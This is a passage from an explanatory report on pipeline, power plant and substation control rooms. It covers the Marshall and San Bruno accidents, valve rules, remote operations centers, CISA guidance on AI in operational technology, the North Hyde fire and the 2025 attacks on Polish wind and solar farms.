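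The next crew restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. Enbridge's procedures required controllers to shut a pipeline down if they couldn't resolve column separation within ten minutes, but a shift leader and the analyst on duty told the controller to keep pumping. He continued for about an hour at roughly 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons. He told a colleague at the terminal that either the line had drained during the stop or it was leaking.

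A supervisor then supported a second attempt, which lasted half an hour and failed in the same way. At 10:16 a.m., a shift leader on the third crew asked a regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk along the pipeline. The manager advised against it, partly because nobody had reported a spill by phone, and said he was comfortable with another restart.

Residents had been calling the local emergency number about a smell since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched the area without finding the source. The control room learned of the spill at 11:17 a.m., when a worker from another utility called to report oil in a creek. Controllers began closing valves remotely a minute later and sealed off a 2.95-mile section.

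The pipeline spilled about 843,000 gallons, and Enbridge had pumped 81% of that during the two restarts. Finding the oil during the ten-hour stop could have prevented that part of the spill. The company had a maintenance shop in Marshall, and an employee there confirmed the leak 24 minutes after the utility worker's call. A pipeline crew searching at night might have failed, as the firefighters did, but it would have known to start near the pump station where the pressure had fallen to zero.

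Neither understaffing nor inexperience explains the first mistake well. The controller at the time of the rupture had 29 years' experience. He was requalifying after six months' leave, under a mentor with 30 years' experience, and was also responsible for three other pipelines. The NTSB listed inadequate training of control room staff and poor management of cracks in the pipe among the accident's causes, but not the number of lines per controller.

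There was also no shortage of people who could have stopped the restarts. Two controllers, several shift leaders, two analysts, a supervisor and a regional manager all had some part in the decisions. But they were interpreting the same instruments, and each could be reassured by the others' explanation. A worker beside the creek would have had different evidence. The handover made matters worse because one of the second crew's shift leaders did not hear about the earlier leak alarm. PHMSA has since required controllers to train together with the people who advise them.

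### Ninety-five minutes at San Bruno

Less than seven weeks later, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. Eight people died, and the fire destroyed 38 homes. Here the control room staff knew quite soon that something had burst, but they had no remotely operated valves close to the break.

The 2010 San Bruno accident began with poorly planned electrical work at a gas terminal 39 miles to the south. According to the *Description of the September 9, 2010, San Bruno Gas Transmission Pipe Rupture* by California's utility regulator, the CPUC, a regulating valve lost its signal and opened fully, as it was designed to do. A backup valve that needed no electronic signal limited the pressure to about 386 pounds per square inch, but a badly welded section of pipe from 1956 still ruptured.

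All but one of the times in the timetable below come from the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to PHMSA about the accident. The other is from PHMSA's later rule on valves (2022).

| Time | Event | Minutes after the rupture |
|---|---|---|
| 6:11 p.m. | The pipeline bursts | 0 |
| 6:35 p.m. | Two mechanics report to a company yard on their own initiative | 24 |
| 7:06 p.m. | The mechanics leave for the valves | 55 |
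| 7:20 p.m. | They reach the first valve | 69 |
| 7:29 p.m. | The control room closes remote valves at a station farther away | 78 |
| 7:30 p.m. | The mechanics close the first valve by hand | 79 |
| 7:46 p.m. | They close the second valve by hand | 95 |

The mechanics took 40 minutes to drive to the valves and close them, less than half of the total time. They had already spent 31 minutes at the yard, and the NTSB thought the delay would have been longer if they had waited for official orders. Control room operators could also have reduced the flow earlier with the remote valves they did have, but they closed them only when a supervisor who had joined the mechanics asked.

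Part of the problem was that the controllers couldn't tell where the break was. One said he knew within seven minutes that this pipeline had broken, but 44 minutes after the rupture another still thought the fire came from a smaller distribution line. PG&E had few pressure sensors on the pipeline and no software to detect leaks as they happened.

A PG&E manager acknowledged that remote valves could have saved about an hour. Automatic valves, which close without a controller when the pressure drops, might have saved more. The pressure at the station to the north fell from 386 to 200 pounds per square inch in three minutes, more than enough to trigger one.

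PG&E had considered remotely operated valves in 2006 and decided that they would do little for safety, reasoning that most of the damage from a rupture occurs in the first 30 seconds. Valves can't prevent the first explosion, but the burning gas at San Bruno kept firefighters out of the area, and the NTSB concluded that an earlier shutoff would probably have meant a smaller fire and less damage.

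The two accidents support different remedies. At San Bruno, workers had to travel to the valves to close them, and motorized valves could have been closed sooner. At Marshall, the motorized valves closed within minutes once they were used, but nobody used them for 17 hours because nobody had gone to check the pipeline for a leak.

### The valve rule of 2022

After more than a decade, PHMSA responded with a 2022 rule requiring remotely operated or automatic valves on most newly built or entirely replaced onshore gas transmission and hazardous liquid pipelines at least six inches in diameter. A pipeline counts as entirely replaced if the company replaces at least two miles of pipe within any five-mile stretch over two years. The valves must close as soon as practicable, and no more than 30 minutes after the company identifies a rupture.

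Gas pipelines in thinly populated areas don't need the valves if a rupture would endanger people only within 150 feet. Rural gathering lines, which collect oil from wells, needed them only where they crossed water more than 100 feet wide. In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down the requirements for all oil and gas gathering lines because PHMSA had not properly weighed the rule's costs and benefits for them.

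A company can also ask to use a hand-operated valve as an equivalent. It must show that the valve would be just as safe in that location and that a remote or automatic one is infeasible, and it must hold drills for the workers who would close it. One factor it can cite is the availability of labor. A labor shortage, which usually pushes companies toward remote operation, could therefore help a company justify keeping a hand-operated valve.

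The largest gap in PHMSA's valve rule is existing pipelines. Hall (2020) testified for the NTSB to a California Senate committee that the proposed rule would not have helped at San Bruno. The final rule would not have required new valves on that pipeline either, unless PG&E had replaced enough of it. This helps explain the rule's low cost, which PHMSA estimated at $5.9 million a year for the whole industry. By comparison, the cleanup at Marshall had cost about $767 million by October 2011.

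The 30-minute limit is less strict than it appears because it runs from when the company identifies the rupture, not when the pipe bursts. PG&E confirmed the San Bruno rupture at 7:25 p.m., according to the state regulator, and isolated it 21 minutes later. Enbridge began closing valves a minute after the call from Marshall. By that measure, both companies acted within the limit. But a regulator could argue that PG&E had identified the rupture by 6:53 p.m., when a controller told a supervisor he was certain which line had broken. The company would then have missed the deadline by 23 minutes.

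PHMSA tried to address this by requiring written procedures for recognizing a rupture and by defining the warning signs that companies must investigate. The rule also requires companies to call the local emergency number as soon as they learn of a possible rupture. At Marshall, such a call could have linked the controllers' alarms to residents' complaints about the smell, but only if someone in Edmonton had taken the alarms as a sign of a rupture.

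The type of valve also determines whether a person has to act. A remote-control valve stays open until a controller closes it, while an automatic valve closes by itself. Some newer automatic models alert the control room before closing, so a controller can override them to prevent an unnecessary shutdown. If the controller misses the alert, the valve still shuts off the gas.

### Running Colonial by hand

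Shutting a pipeline down is much easier than running it without its control system. Every year, companies have to test their communication plan for manual operation. But PHMSA explains that a company needs only procedures for shutting down safely and checking that the pipe stays intact if it doesn't intend to keep pumping after losing SCADA. If it does, it needs qualified people who can reach the stations, a way to talk to them, and equipment they can operate by hand.

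Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel about 5,500 miles through the South and up the East Coast, shut down its system in May 2021 after criminals attacked its computers with ransomware. During the shutdown, the company manually operated some of its smaller branch lines and, for a limited time, one of its main lines from Greensboro, North Carolina, to Maryland. These lines could deliver fuel already in storage, but they could not replace the main lines from the Gulf Coast refineries. Colonial began restarting the whole system after five days, by which time many filling stations in the Southeast had run out of fuel.

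In 2022 PHMSA proposed penalties of nearly $1 million against Colonial. It alleged, among other things, that the company had not prepared adequately for a manual restart and that this had contributed to the disruption. More preparation would have helped, but running the main lines by hand would still have required trained people at pump stations across many states, taking instructions by telephone or radio. A company that normally runs those stations from a control room has little reason to employ that many people for an emergency that may never happen.

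## Remote operations centers for power plants, and AI in the control room

Owners of gas-fired power plants must also decide how many people to keep for rare events. Many of these plants run only when demand peaks, so their operators spend most of their shifts waiting and get little practice at starting the units. A remote operations center lets one team watch or run several plants from a single room. Dam owners already used this arrangement, which has since spread to gas, coal, wind and solar plants and to large batteries.

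Operators who move to a remote center work farther from the equipment. Software is also taking over some of their console work, including some decisions.

### Centers that advise and centers that control

Some centers only monitor plants and give advice. Power Magazine's *How Remote Operations Centers Are Reshaping Power Plant Operations*, an interview with Andrew Robson of the equipment maker Siemens Energy, gives an example from Germany. A remote team noticed unusual vibration in a gas turbine, confirmed that a fault was developing and advised the plant to do maintenance. The plant's own managers and mechanics had to act on the advice, because the team could not repair the turbine remotely.

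Operators at other centers start, stop and adjust the units themselves. NAES, a company that runs power plants for their owners, has advertised for operators to work at a center inside a power plant in Tracy, California. These operators run gas turbines at a growing number of remote sites, and charge and discharge batteries in response to grid signals. Siemens Energy runs the Leipheim gas plant in Bavaria entirely from a center in Erlangen. In a grid emergency, operators there can bring the plant up to 300 megawatts within 30 minutes.

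The same center can both monitor and control plants. According to Robson, Siemens Energy usually begins with monitoring, then gradually takes control once its staff have checked that the systems work. A plant's connection to a remote center is therefore weak evidence that its operators have left.

GE Digital's *Remote Operations* (2020), a sales document, describes one customer that uses remote control only to start a distant gas plant and check that it has started properly before sending an operator there. Another customer runs unstaffed units in a storm-prone coastal area. GE Digital doesn't name either plant.

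Losing the connection is more serious when nobody is on site. Siemens Energy uses several independent links, including mobile networks and sometimes satellites, and if one of its control rooms fails, another can take over. If every link to an unstaffed plant fails, the company sends an operator. If the operator takes too long, automatic equipment shuts the unit down. This protects the machinery, but the grid loses the plant's output. A plant like Leipheim exists to support the grid in an emergency, but a widespread blackout could knock out the communications it depends on.

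### How many plants one center runs

*Remote Integrated Operations*, by Benson and Lewis, describes several fleets that use remote centers. Both work for Emerson, which sells control systems for such centers. For the American fleets in the table, the paper gives only the utility's region, not its name. A simple-cycle plant has only gas turbines, while a combined-cycle plant also uses the turbines' waste heat to make steam and generate more electricity.

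| Fleet | Plants | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Southeastern US | 12 combined-cycle units and 2 simple-cycle sites | Over 14,000 MW |
| Midwestern US | 11 simple-cycle sites with 34 turbines | 2,690 MW |
| Central eastern US | 8 simple-cycle sites with 50 turbines | 4,800 MW |
| AES Gener, Chile | 6 coal units, plus hydro, solar and batteries | About 1,820 MW |

Benson and Lewis give no staffing figures, so any count of the jobs saved is an estimate. If each of the 11 midwestern sites had one round-the-clock post, the utility would have needed about 55 operators, while a center with two such posts would need about ten. But some sites may have had operators only by day, or only when the turbines were due to run. If so, the center saved far fewer jobs. Combined-cycle and coal plants would probably save fewer still, because their boilers, pumps and water treatment need more attention on site.

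Wind and solar centers work differently. Benson and Lewis note that one center can cover well over a thousand generating units, each of which matters little by itself. If a single wind turbine stops, the grid loses a few megawatts and the repair can usually wait for a crew. Wind and solar operators therefore spend more time comparing data across the fleet, and some centers monitor the equipment without controlling it. Wind turbines never had their own operators, so a wind center does not replace on-site operators the way a gas center can.

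Running a gas plant remotely may also require changes to the plant itself. Combined Cycle Journal's *501F Best Practices* describes how workers at the Rolling Hills gas plant replaced a hand valve, used to balance the fuel pressure before a start, with one that the control system could move. They then programmed the entire starting sequence, so an operator now presses one button per unit. The system balances the pressure, opens the main fuel valve, starts the fuel heater, resets any trips (automatic shutdowns), begins turning the turbine slowly and, after a set time, starts it.

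Previously, the turbine could not start until someone had adjusted the hand valve. Someone must still press a button, but that person may be far away and sees only what the instruments show. Because the reset is automatic, operators also have one less occasion to ask why a unit tripped. The program makes it harder to miss a step, which was one of the plant's aims and matters most for operators who rarely start a turbine.

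### Retirements and the number of operators

Equipment makers say that owners need remote centers because experienced operators are retiring. Power Magazine writes in the introduction to its interview that veterans are retiring faster than new workers can replace them, and Robson makes a similar argument. His company sells an alternative to hiring, and he gives no figures on vacancies.

Official figures support part of the labor-shortage argument for remote operations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*, updated in August 2026, counts 43,700 people in these jobs, including those in nuclear reactor control rooms. The bureau expects about 3,400 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or leave for other reasons. Over ten years, those openings would equal 78% of the current workforce. New operators typically need several years of on-site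 training, so a plant that waits for a retirement before hiring will be short a qualified operator for some time.

But openings do not by themselves mean a shortage. Operators of non-nuclear power plants earn a median of $102,040 a year, twice the median for all jobs, and typically need only a high school diploma to start. That pay should make a national shortage easier to avoid than in water treatment, where the median is about $60,000, though plants in remote places may still struggle to recruit.

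The number of non-nuclear power plant operators is falling slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 29,800 in 2025, enough to fill about 6,000 round-the-clock posts, and projects 28,300 in 2035, a 5% decline. Its previous projection, reproduced in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, was an 11% decline, from 31,600 in 2024 to 28,000 in 2034. Both projections end at about 28,000, so the new decline is smaller mainly because it starts from a lower number.

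The bureau expects modern control rooms to automate some tasks and let each operator do more, which will limit new jobs. It treats automation as a cause of the decline, whereas the equipment makers present it as a response to a lack of workers. Both could be true at different plants. Benson and Lewis's reasons for building a center include difficulty recruiting and keeping staff, but also cost savings, consistent operation and easier scheduling. The first reason they list for AES Gener in Chile is to "reduce manpower", which suggests a cost saving, though a company expecting many retirements might have the same goal.

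Nuclear plants have less freedom to share operators. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that a reactor operator needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and must get a new one to work at another plant. This could hinder microreactors, very small reactors that some developers hope to run remotely in groups. One operator could need a separate license for each site, unless the commission treated identical reactors as a single plant. The license also doesn't settle whether an operator may run a reactor from another location.

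### What Japan allows at thermal plants

Until 2021, Japan required qualified technicians to watch large thermal plants from the premises at all times. *新エネルギー等の保安規制高度化事業委託調査（火力発電所の遠隔監視に向けた要件等検討事業）報告書* (2020), a study for Japan's industry ministry, METI, reports that the rule covered all steam plants and gas turbines of at least 10 megawatts. The rule did not define constant watching, which could in principle have meant anything from unbroken monitoring to a daily check. Many technicians already sat in control rooms several hundred meters from the machinery.

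The study identified nine ways to divide monitoring and control between the plant and another location. The old rule allowed only the four in which technicians monitored and controlled the plant on site. An outside center could assist them but not replace them.

METI's *火力発電所における遠隔常時監視制御の導入に向けた対応について* (2021) set out a plan to let owners stop keeping technicians on the premises to watch a plant, provided the plant had reliable constant monitoring and could be controlled or stopped safely when something went wrong. METI followed it with *汽力及び大型ガスタービン発電所における遠隔常時監視制御導入の手引き* (2021), a guide for owners dated April 1, 2021. Technicians must staff the remote center at all times, so the round-the-clock post moves there but still has to be filled. The owner saves labor by having one center serve several plants.

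Large thermal plants still needed people on site after the change. According to the 2020 study, emergency workers must remain at the plant to put out fires or isolate damaged equipment. These workers don't have to be qualified technicians. At many plants, however, the control room operators were also the emergency crew, so an owner who moves them out has to find other people for emergency work. As under Virginia's law on water plants, the change may reduce the need for scarce skills more than the total number of workers.

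The study also recommended that someone be able to check the plant on site and stop it safely if the network fails. An earthquake or tsunami could block the roads as well as cut communications, so the study advised keeping enough emergency workers at the plant.

It is unclear how many owners have moved control off site. NITE's *令和7年度電気保安のスマート化推進に関する業界別推進状況の調査・分析業務報告書* (2026), a survey by a government agency, scored 22 responses from thermal power companies on a scale from zero (no plans) to five (fully in use). Remote emergency stopping scored 3.8 in 2025, up from 3.6 in 2021, while remote restarting of tripped equipment fell from 3.5 to 3.3. But the survey counts control from a room on site as remote, so high scores don't show that operators have left the plant. NITE also suspects that companies keen on new technology were more likely to respond in some parts of the survey.

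### Japan's aging workforce and its growing equipment

Japan's industry ministry (METI) cites a labor shortage as a reason for wider use of remote monitoring. Its *電気保安分野を巡る環境変化を見据えた中長期的な安全確保に向けて* (2026) estimates that the country will be short of about 50,000 electrical safety workers by 2040 unless companies adopt measures such as AI and robots. These workers include people who build, operate, inspect and repair equipment. The estimate is based partly on a survey answered by 656 companies.

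| Work | Workers now | Available in 2040 | Needed in 2040 | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power generation | 22,000 | 21,000 | 33,000 | 12,000 |
| Transmission and distribution | 149,000 | 138,000 | 168,000 | 30,000 |
| Customers' equipment | 21,000 | 20,000 | 26,000 | 6,000 |

Most of this shortage comes from expected growth in equipment. The workforce would shrink by about 13,000, while the number of workers needed would rise by about 36,000. In power generation, the loss of workers accounts for only about 1,000 of the 12,000-worker shortage. The ministry expects solar power to grow from about 10% of Japan's electricity in 2023 to between 23% and 29% in 2040, and solar plants already have few operators. Remote control of thermal plants could free some skilled workers, but it would not eliminate most of the shortage.

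There is also direct evidence of failed recruitment, which the American equipment makers' account lacks. Only 34% of the companies with 100 employees or fewer met their targets for hiring new graduates in 2024, compared with about 80% of larger companies. Pay may be part of the reason. Electrical safety workers in Japan earn about 10% more than the national average, while those in the United States earn 39% more than the American average.

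METI has already relaxed several rules on visits and supervision:

- **Inspections.** Contractors who look after customers' electrical equipment normally visit once a month. Since the 2025 fiscal year, they can visit every three months if the owner replaces aging equipment on schedule and monitors it remotely for current leaks and overloading.
- **Travel time.** A chief engineer who supervised several sites used to have to be within two hours of each. Since June 2022, a technician whom the engineer directs can meet the limit instead.
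- **Number of sites.** In January 2026, the ministry published conditions for engineers who supervise seven or more sites. The owner must have enough people to respond if an earthquake causes trouble at several of them at once.

The two-hour limit is twice the response time that consultants accepted for the Missouri River dams. It may be reasonable for a solar plant that can safely stay disconnected until someone arrives, but two hours is a long time to leave a fire or an oil leak unattended.

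The ministry also made it easier to qualify by offering the main licensing exam more often and cutting the experience required of contractors who complete practical training from as much as five years to two. The number of chief engineers in the main contractors' associations had been falling but began to rise in the 2024 fiscal year. The timing suggests that easier entry helped and that remote monitoring is not the only way to deal with the shortage.

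### What AI does at the console

AI in control rooms mostly analyzes data and makes recommendations. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes where companies typically use different kinds of AI. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, including SCADA. Models that predict faults from measurements usually run close to the equipment. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, usually run in the business network, sometimes on data copied from the plant.

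The table sorts the main uses by how much the software does before a person steps in. Emerson's examples come from sales material, and some of CISA's are possible rather than established uses.

| Use | Role of the software | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining rules and passing on staff knowledge (Emerson) | Summarizes | The employee who reads the answer |
| Finding early signs of a turbine fault (Siemens Energy) | Recommends | Engineers at the center, then the plant's managers |
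| Judging inspection results (Japanese thermal plants) | Recommends | The inspector or maintenance manager |
| Predicting changes in grid frequency (CISA) | Recommends | The control room operator |
| Proposing which plants to run (Emerson) | Recommends | Probably the company's dispatcher |
| Balancing loads or keeping equipment in a safe state (CISA) | Can issue commands | Nobody, before each command |

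At Siemens Energy, software looks for patterns in the measurements, and engineers check each finding before they advise a plant. People can therefore reject a bad recommendation either at the center or at the plant. They are less likely to catch a fault that the software misses, because an engineer who watches many plants depends on the software to decide where to look.

Japanese thermal plants are adopting such tools unevenly. NITE asked companies about four uses of AI or advanced statistics: predicting faults, estimating how long equipment will last, helping inspectors judge their results, and judging results automatically. For each of the last three, about half the companies were still considering it or had no plans, while around 30% were testing it or using it in part. The survey counts AI and older statistical methods together, so the use of AI alone is probably lower.

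NITE recommends keeping existing protective devices in place while trying new software. A company can then collect evidence on how well the software predicts faults without relying on it for safety.

The starting program at Rolling Hills automates work at the console without AI. It follows fixed steps that the plant's staff wrote, so an engineer can read it and know what it will do next. Benson and Lewis call this kind of sequence a "virtual operator" and recommend it to reduce the workload in remote centers. Such a sequence may remove more manual steps than an AI model that only gives advice.

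### When software moves the valves

AI has directly controlled part of an industrial plant, though the plant made chemicals rather than supplying electricity or water. In early 2022, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an AI program run a distillation process in Japan for 35 days. The program learned by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error. It adjusted valves without a person approving each change. Operators had previously set these valves by hand because conventional automatic controls could not manage the process well enough.

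The trial showed that such a program can handle a difficult routine task for 35 days, but that is too short to show how it would cope with rare failures. The trial also covered only one process at one plant. A distillation column differs from a power grid, where a mistaken command can cut off customers within seconds.

### What CISA and its partners recommend

CISA published its guidance in December 2025 with other American security agencies and counterparts in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary and covers all critical infrastructure, including power plants, dams and waterworks.

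CISA wants companies to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. When AI only makes recommendations, engineers can review them through their existing process for approving changes. Direct control needs more caution because a problem can grow before an operator notices it. CISA and its partner agencies advise setting safety limits, comparing the AI's data with readings from other sensors and adding points where a person must intervene. They also warn that large language models almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions, because they can produce plausible but false information.

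A person can't approve every command in a fast process, so safety limits set in advance are more practical. Protection relays disconnect a faulty line without human approval for much the same reason. People then control the AI by choosing the limits and deciding when to switch it off. CISA accordingly advises owners to require in their contracts that the operator, not the supplier, controls whether AI features are on.

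Every process that uses AI should also have a fallback, either conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's results can get before the plant stops using it, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace it. CISA also recommends logging the AI's actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can trace them.

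CISA is also concerned that workers who rely on AI will lose the skills to run equipment without it. The agency recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature and vibration sensors or their own senses. Workers at a remote center can compare sensor readings, but they can't smell burning insulation or feel a pump shaking.

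## Incidents at unstaffed substations in Britain, Poland and Ukraine

A fire at a London substation in March 2025 showed that utilities can handle only part of an emergency remotely. Most customers had power again within an hour of the blackout, but firefighters had to wait outside the fence for six hours while engineers made the equipment safe, partly by hand. In Ukraine in 2015 and Poland in December 2025, attackers disabled or misused the remote controls, so recovery depended on workers who could reach the equipment.

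### An empty site in west London

North Hyde substation supplies Hayes and the surrounding part of west London, and provides one of Heathrow Airport's three connections to the grid. National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, controls the 275-kilovolt section. SSEN, the local distribution company, controls the lower-voltage sections.

The North Hyde substation was probably empty when a transformer caught fire there late on March 20. The government and the energy regulator asked NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, to investigate. Its *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) notes that employees were less likely to be there at night, and National Grid's standby engineer arrived about half an hour after the first fault. According to National Grid's *Our control centre*, engineers in a single center operate the high-voltage network around the clock and monitor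 more than 300 substations. North Hyde therefore seems to have been a typical unstaffed site.

The times below come from NESO's final report, except for 00:11, which comes from NESO's *North Hyde Review Interim Report* (2025).

| Time | Event | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 23:21 | A faulty transformer disconnects and a spare takes over | Automatic equipment |
| 23:22 | The fire brigade gets its first call | A caller |
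| 23:28 | The first fire engine stops outside the fence | Firefighters |
| 23:49 | A second transformer disconnects, and 71,655 customers lose power | Automatic equipment |
| By 23:50 | National Grid's standby engineer arrives | A person on site |
| 00:06 | SSEN starts reconnecting customers through other substations | Probably the control room |
| 00:11 | The standby engineer confirms that the site has no supply | A person on site |
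| 00:34 | SSEN's field staff judge one section safe to re-energize | People on site |
| 00:47 | About 42,000 customers have power again | The control room, perhaps with field staff |
| 01:35 to 05:36 | Engineers isolate equipment for the firefighters | The control room and people on site |
| 05:36 | Firefighters begin tackling the fire | Firefighters |
| 09:49 | SSEN re-energizes the 66-kilovolt section from another substation | SSEN, after the fire brigade gave access |
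| 12:24 | All but two of SSEN's customers have power | SSEN |

Protection relays isolated the faulty transformer in about 110 milliseconds. National Grid kept a spare transformer energized for such a failure. The spare switched in automatically, and no customer lost power.

Relays also triggered the blackout 28 minutes later. The wind had blown the fire toward a cabinet of control wiring for the neighboring transformer, and flying porcelain had probably damaged one of that transformer's high-voltage connections. When its relays disconnected it, they also cut the supply to the undamaged spare, which was on the same circuit.

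Someone watching from a safe distance could have warned the control rooms that the fire was spreading. SSEN might then have moved some customers to other substations before they lost power, and Heathrow could have started preparing. The warning would not have saved the substation, since NESO concluded that heat, smoke and the need to fight the fire safely made it impossible to keep the site running. The warning did not have to come from a resident operator, because firefighters had been at the fence since 23:28 and a direct line from them to the control rooms might have worked just as well.

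### How much of the switching was remote

SSEN reconnected about 42,000 customers in 41 minutes by linking their local networks to substations that still had power. It is unclear how much of this the control room did remotely, but the speed suggests it did most of it, because crews would have had little time to drive between switches. SSEN's *Storm Jocelyn Update north of Scotland* describes the control room restoring power remotely where possible while crews repaired damage. That update covers a storm in Scotland, so it is evidence of the company's general practice but not of what happened in London.

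At least one step in restoring power depended on people at North Hyde. At 00:34, SSEN's field staff judged that the indoor 22-kilovolt section, which feeds much of the local network, was safe to re-energize. It was live five minutes later. They ruled out the outdoor 66-kilovolt section because smoke hid the equipment and could have caused electricity to arc across it. Even if the control room sent every command, it apparently needed people on site to tell it which equipment was safe to use.

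Between 00:47 and 04:00, SSEN restored roughly 20,000 more customers, at about a tenth of the earlier rate. Reconnection may have slowed because crews were by then operating switches by hand, or because engineers were taking care not to overload the remaining cables. By 04:00 those cables were fully loaded, and 4,868 households were still without power. More field workers could not have helped, because these households had to wait until SSEN could use the 66-kilovolt section again.

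### Six hours outside the fence

The firefighters arrived at 23:28 and began tackling the fire at 05:36. In between, they laid out hoses and waited for National Grid's safety permits. National Grid had explained to the fire brigade, at a nearby substation in the 2023–24 financial year, that firefighters must stay out of the compound until a Senior Authorised Person, an engineer qualified to issue the permits, had arrived.

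A control room can open breakers remotely, but workers at North Hyde also had to attach portable earths by hand, a deliberate safety step that limited how fast work could proceed. Portable earths are heavy cables that connect a conductor to the ground, so that it stays safe to approach even if someone closes the wrong switch. Remote permits like Shanghai's would not have removed the need to attach them by hand.

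Having a qualified engineer on site from the start would have saved little time. The standby engineer arrived 29 minutes after the first fault, but switching did not begin until 01:35, an hour and 45 minutes later. The fire had ruled out a simpler approach, so engineers needed additional isolation points at North Hyde and at Iver, another substation, and had to write a complex permit covering three locations. NESO considered the four hours of switching reasonable in the conditions.

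A resident engineer might therefore have shortened the six-hour wait by about half an hour. Several engineers working at the different locations at the same time could have saved more time. An operator without the authority to issue permits would have saved almost none.

National Grid also failed to give the firefighters the site information package they should have received on arrival. An operator on site could have handed it over, but the fire brigade thought the information would probably not have changed its approach, since engineers still had to make the site safe.

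Nobody was injured, but an operator inspecting the transformer at 23:21 might have been. The failing transformer threw pieces of porcelain at high speed, and smoke made it hard to see at night.

### The warning from 2018

National Grid had recorded a warning about the transformer almost seven years before the fire. In July 2018, workers took oil samples from its bushings, the insulated fittings through which high-voltage conductors enter the tank. One sample contained enough moisture to indicate an imminent fault under the company's guidance. The company should have kept the transformer out of service until it had replaced the bushing or taken other precautions. It entered the reading in its online system but did not act on it.

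Moisture in that bushing was the most likely cause of the fire. An operator walking past every day could not have seen the damage, which became visible only when specialists took the bushing apart afterwards. Workers also could not take oil samples while the transformer was running. Inspectors visited every three months to check for unusual heat and radio interference, which can indicate an electrical fault. They found nothing wrong in December 2024, and their next survey was due on March 23, three days after the fire.

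National Grid also missed several chances to look again. It had planned basic maintenance on the transformer for these dates:

- **October 2021.** The company postponed the work to deal with higher risks elsewhere.
- **October 2022.** A problem with the neighboring transformer got in the way.
- **September 2024.** A defect at Iver meant that North Hyde had to stay in service.
- **May 2025.** Before the fire, the company moved this date to November to make better use of its resources.

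Basic maintenance did not include sampling the bushings, but workers could have sampled them while the transformer was out of service for it. The first and last postponements may have been due to a shortage of maintenance workers, although "resources" could also mean equipment or time when the grid can spare a transformer. In May 2025, 108 of National Grid's 805 transformers were outside their normal maintenance schedule. That was within the company's target of no more than 15%, so it did not treat the delay at North Hyde as exceptional.

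The automatic fire suppression system had been out of service since at least 2022. A fire risk assessment in July 2024 again found it out of service and made its repair a high priority, but it had still not been repaired by March 2025. National Grid argued that the system would probably have failed against such a violent fire. NESO could not establish what difference it would have made.

Someone with the authority to take the transformer out of service needed to be responsible for acting on the warning, but that person could have worked anywhere. National Grid already employed people who knew about the broken fire system, and the workers who took the samples had stood next to the transformer. The best argument for a resident operator is that someone responsible for a single site might have kept asking about the fire system and the bad reading, while an engineer who monitors hundreds of substations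 has less reason to pursue either.

In July, the energy regulator Ofgem (2025) announced an investigation of National Grid and attributed the fire to a preventable technical fault. In its 12 recommendations, NESO called for better tracking of known defects, broader fire assessments and improved access for emergency services, and suggested considering continuous monitoring of critical equipment. It did not ask utilities to bring operators back to their substations. The UK Government's *Government Response to NESO's North Hyde Report* (2025), published in November, set a target of about a year for the resulting work.

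### Switching by hand at Heathrow

Unlike North Hyde, Heathrow had trained engineers on site and round-the-clock support from a contractor, but it still took most of a day to restore its power. The airport has three separate supply points, any two of which can carry its peak demand. It does not normally connect them to each other, because a fault on the outside network could then send damaging amounts of power through the airport's own cables.

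When North Hyde failed, generators for the runway lights and essential safety systems started automatically. People had to switch over everything else on that supply point. SSEN told the airport at 01:56 that power was unlikely to return for at least five hours, and Heathrow's engineers began switching at about 02:00. They had restored the main substations by 06:25, all the terminals by 10:56 and the rest of the around 300 smaller substations by 14:23. By then, the airport had closed and canceled or diverted its flights.

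Heathrow's engineers finished the job in the 10 to 12 hours they had expected, although NESO found no evidence that they had ever rehearsed the loss of a whole supply point. Having people nearby still did not make Heathrow's recovery as fast as SSEN's. SSEN had interconnections ready and probably used them remotely, while Heathrow's engineers had to work through their network by hand. NESO thought that automatic switching, or a way to connect the supply points safely, would at least have shortened the outage.

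### Thirty wind and solar farms in Poland

The attacks in Poland on December 29, 2025, damaged remote control more than the power supply. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to cyberattacks, reports in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that attackers damaged equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms. The equipment was in the farms' grid-connection substations, which companies typically leave unstaffed and manage remotely.

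The attackers wrecked the RTUs, so the distribution companies could no longer communicate with the farms or control them. The wind turbines and solar panels kept generating, so the farms' automatic equipment evidently could run without instructions from a control room, at least for a while. CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

That result depended on nothing else going wrong. If operators had needed the farms to reduce their output, they could not have sent the command through the damaged RTUs. They might have had to telephone the owners or send someone. In two cases, the attackers also disabled protection relays, so those relays could not have cleared a fault. Other relays may have provided backup, but staff in a distant control room could not have replaced the missing protection.

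It is unclear who restored the farms' equipment and how long it took. The attackers left some devices unreachable over the network and others unable to start, and CERT Polska concluded that they did this partly to delay recovery. Much of the repair therefore probably required technicians on site with replacement equipment or copies of the old settings.

The speed of repairs would then have depended on the number of technicians. Suppose two people needed a full day at each of 30 farms. A contractor with three pairs would take ten days, and one with ten pairs would take three. Low temperatures, snowstorms and the approaching New Year holiday would have made either schedule harder to keep. Relying on one contractor for repairs is sensible when an unstaffed site has a fault once a year, but that contractor may be overwhelmed when an attacker causes faults at every site on the same morning.

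### A heating plant with people in it

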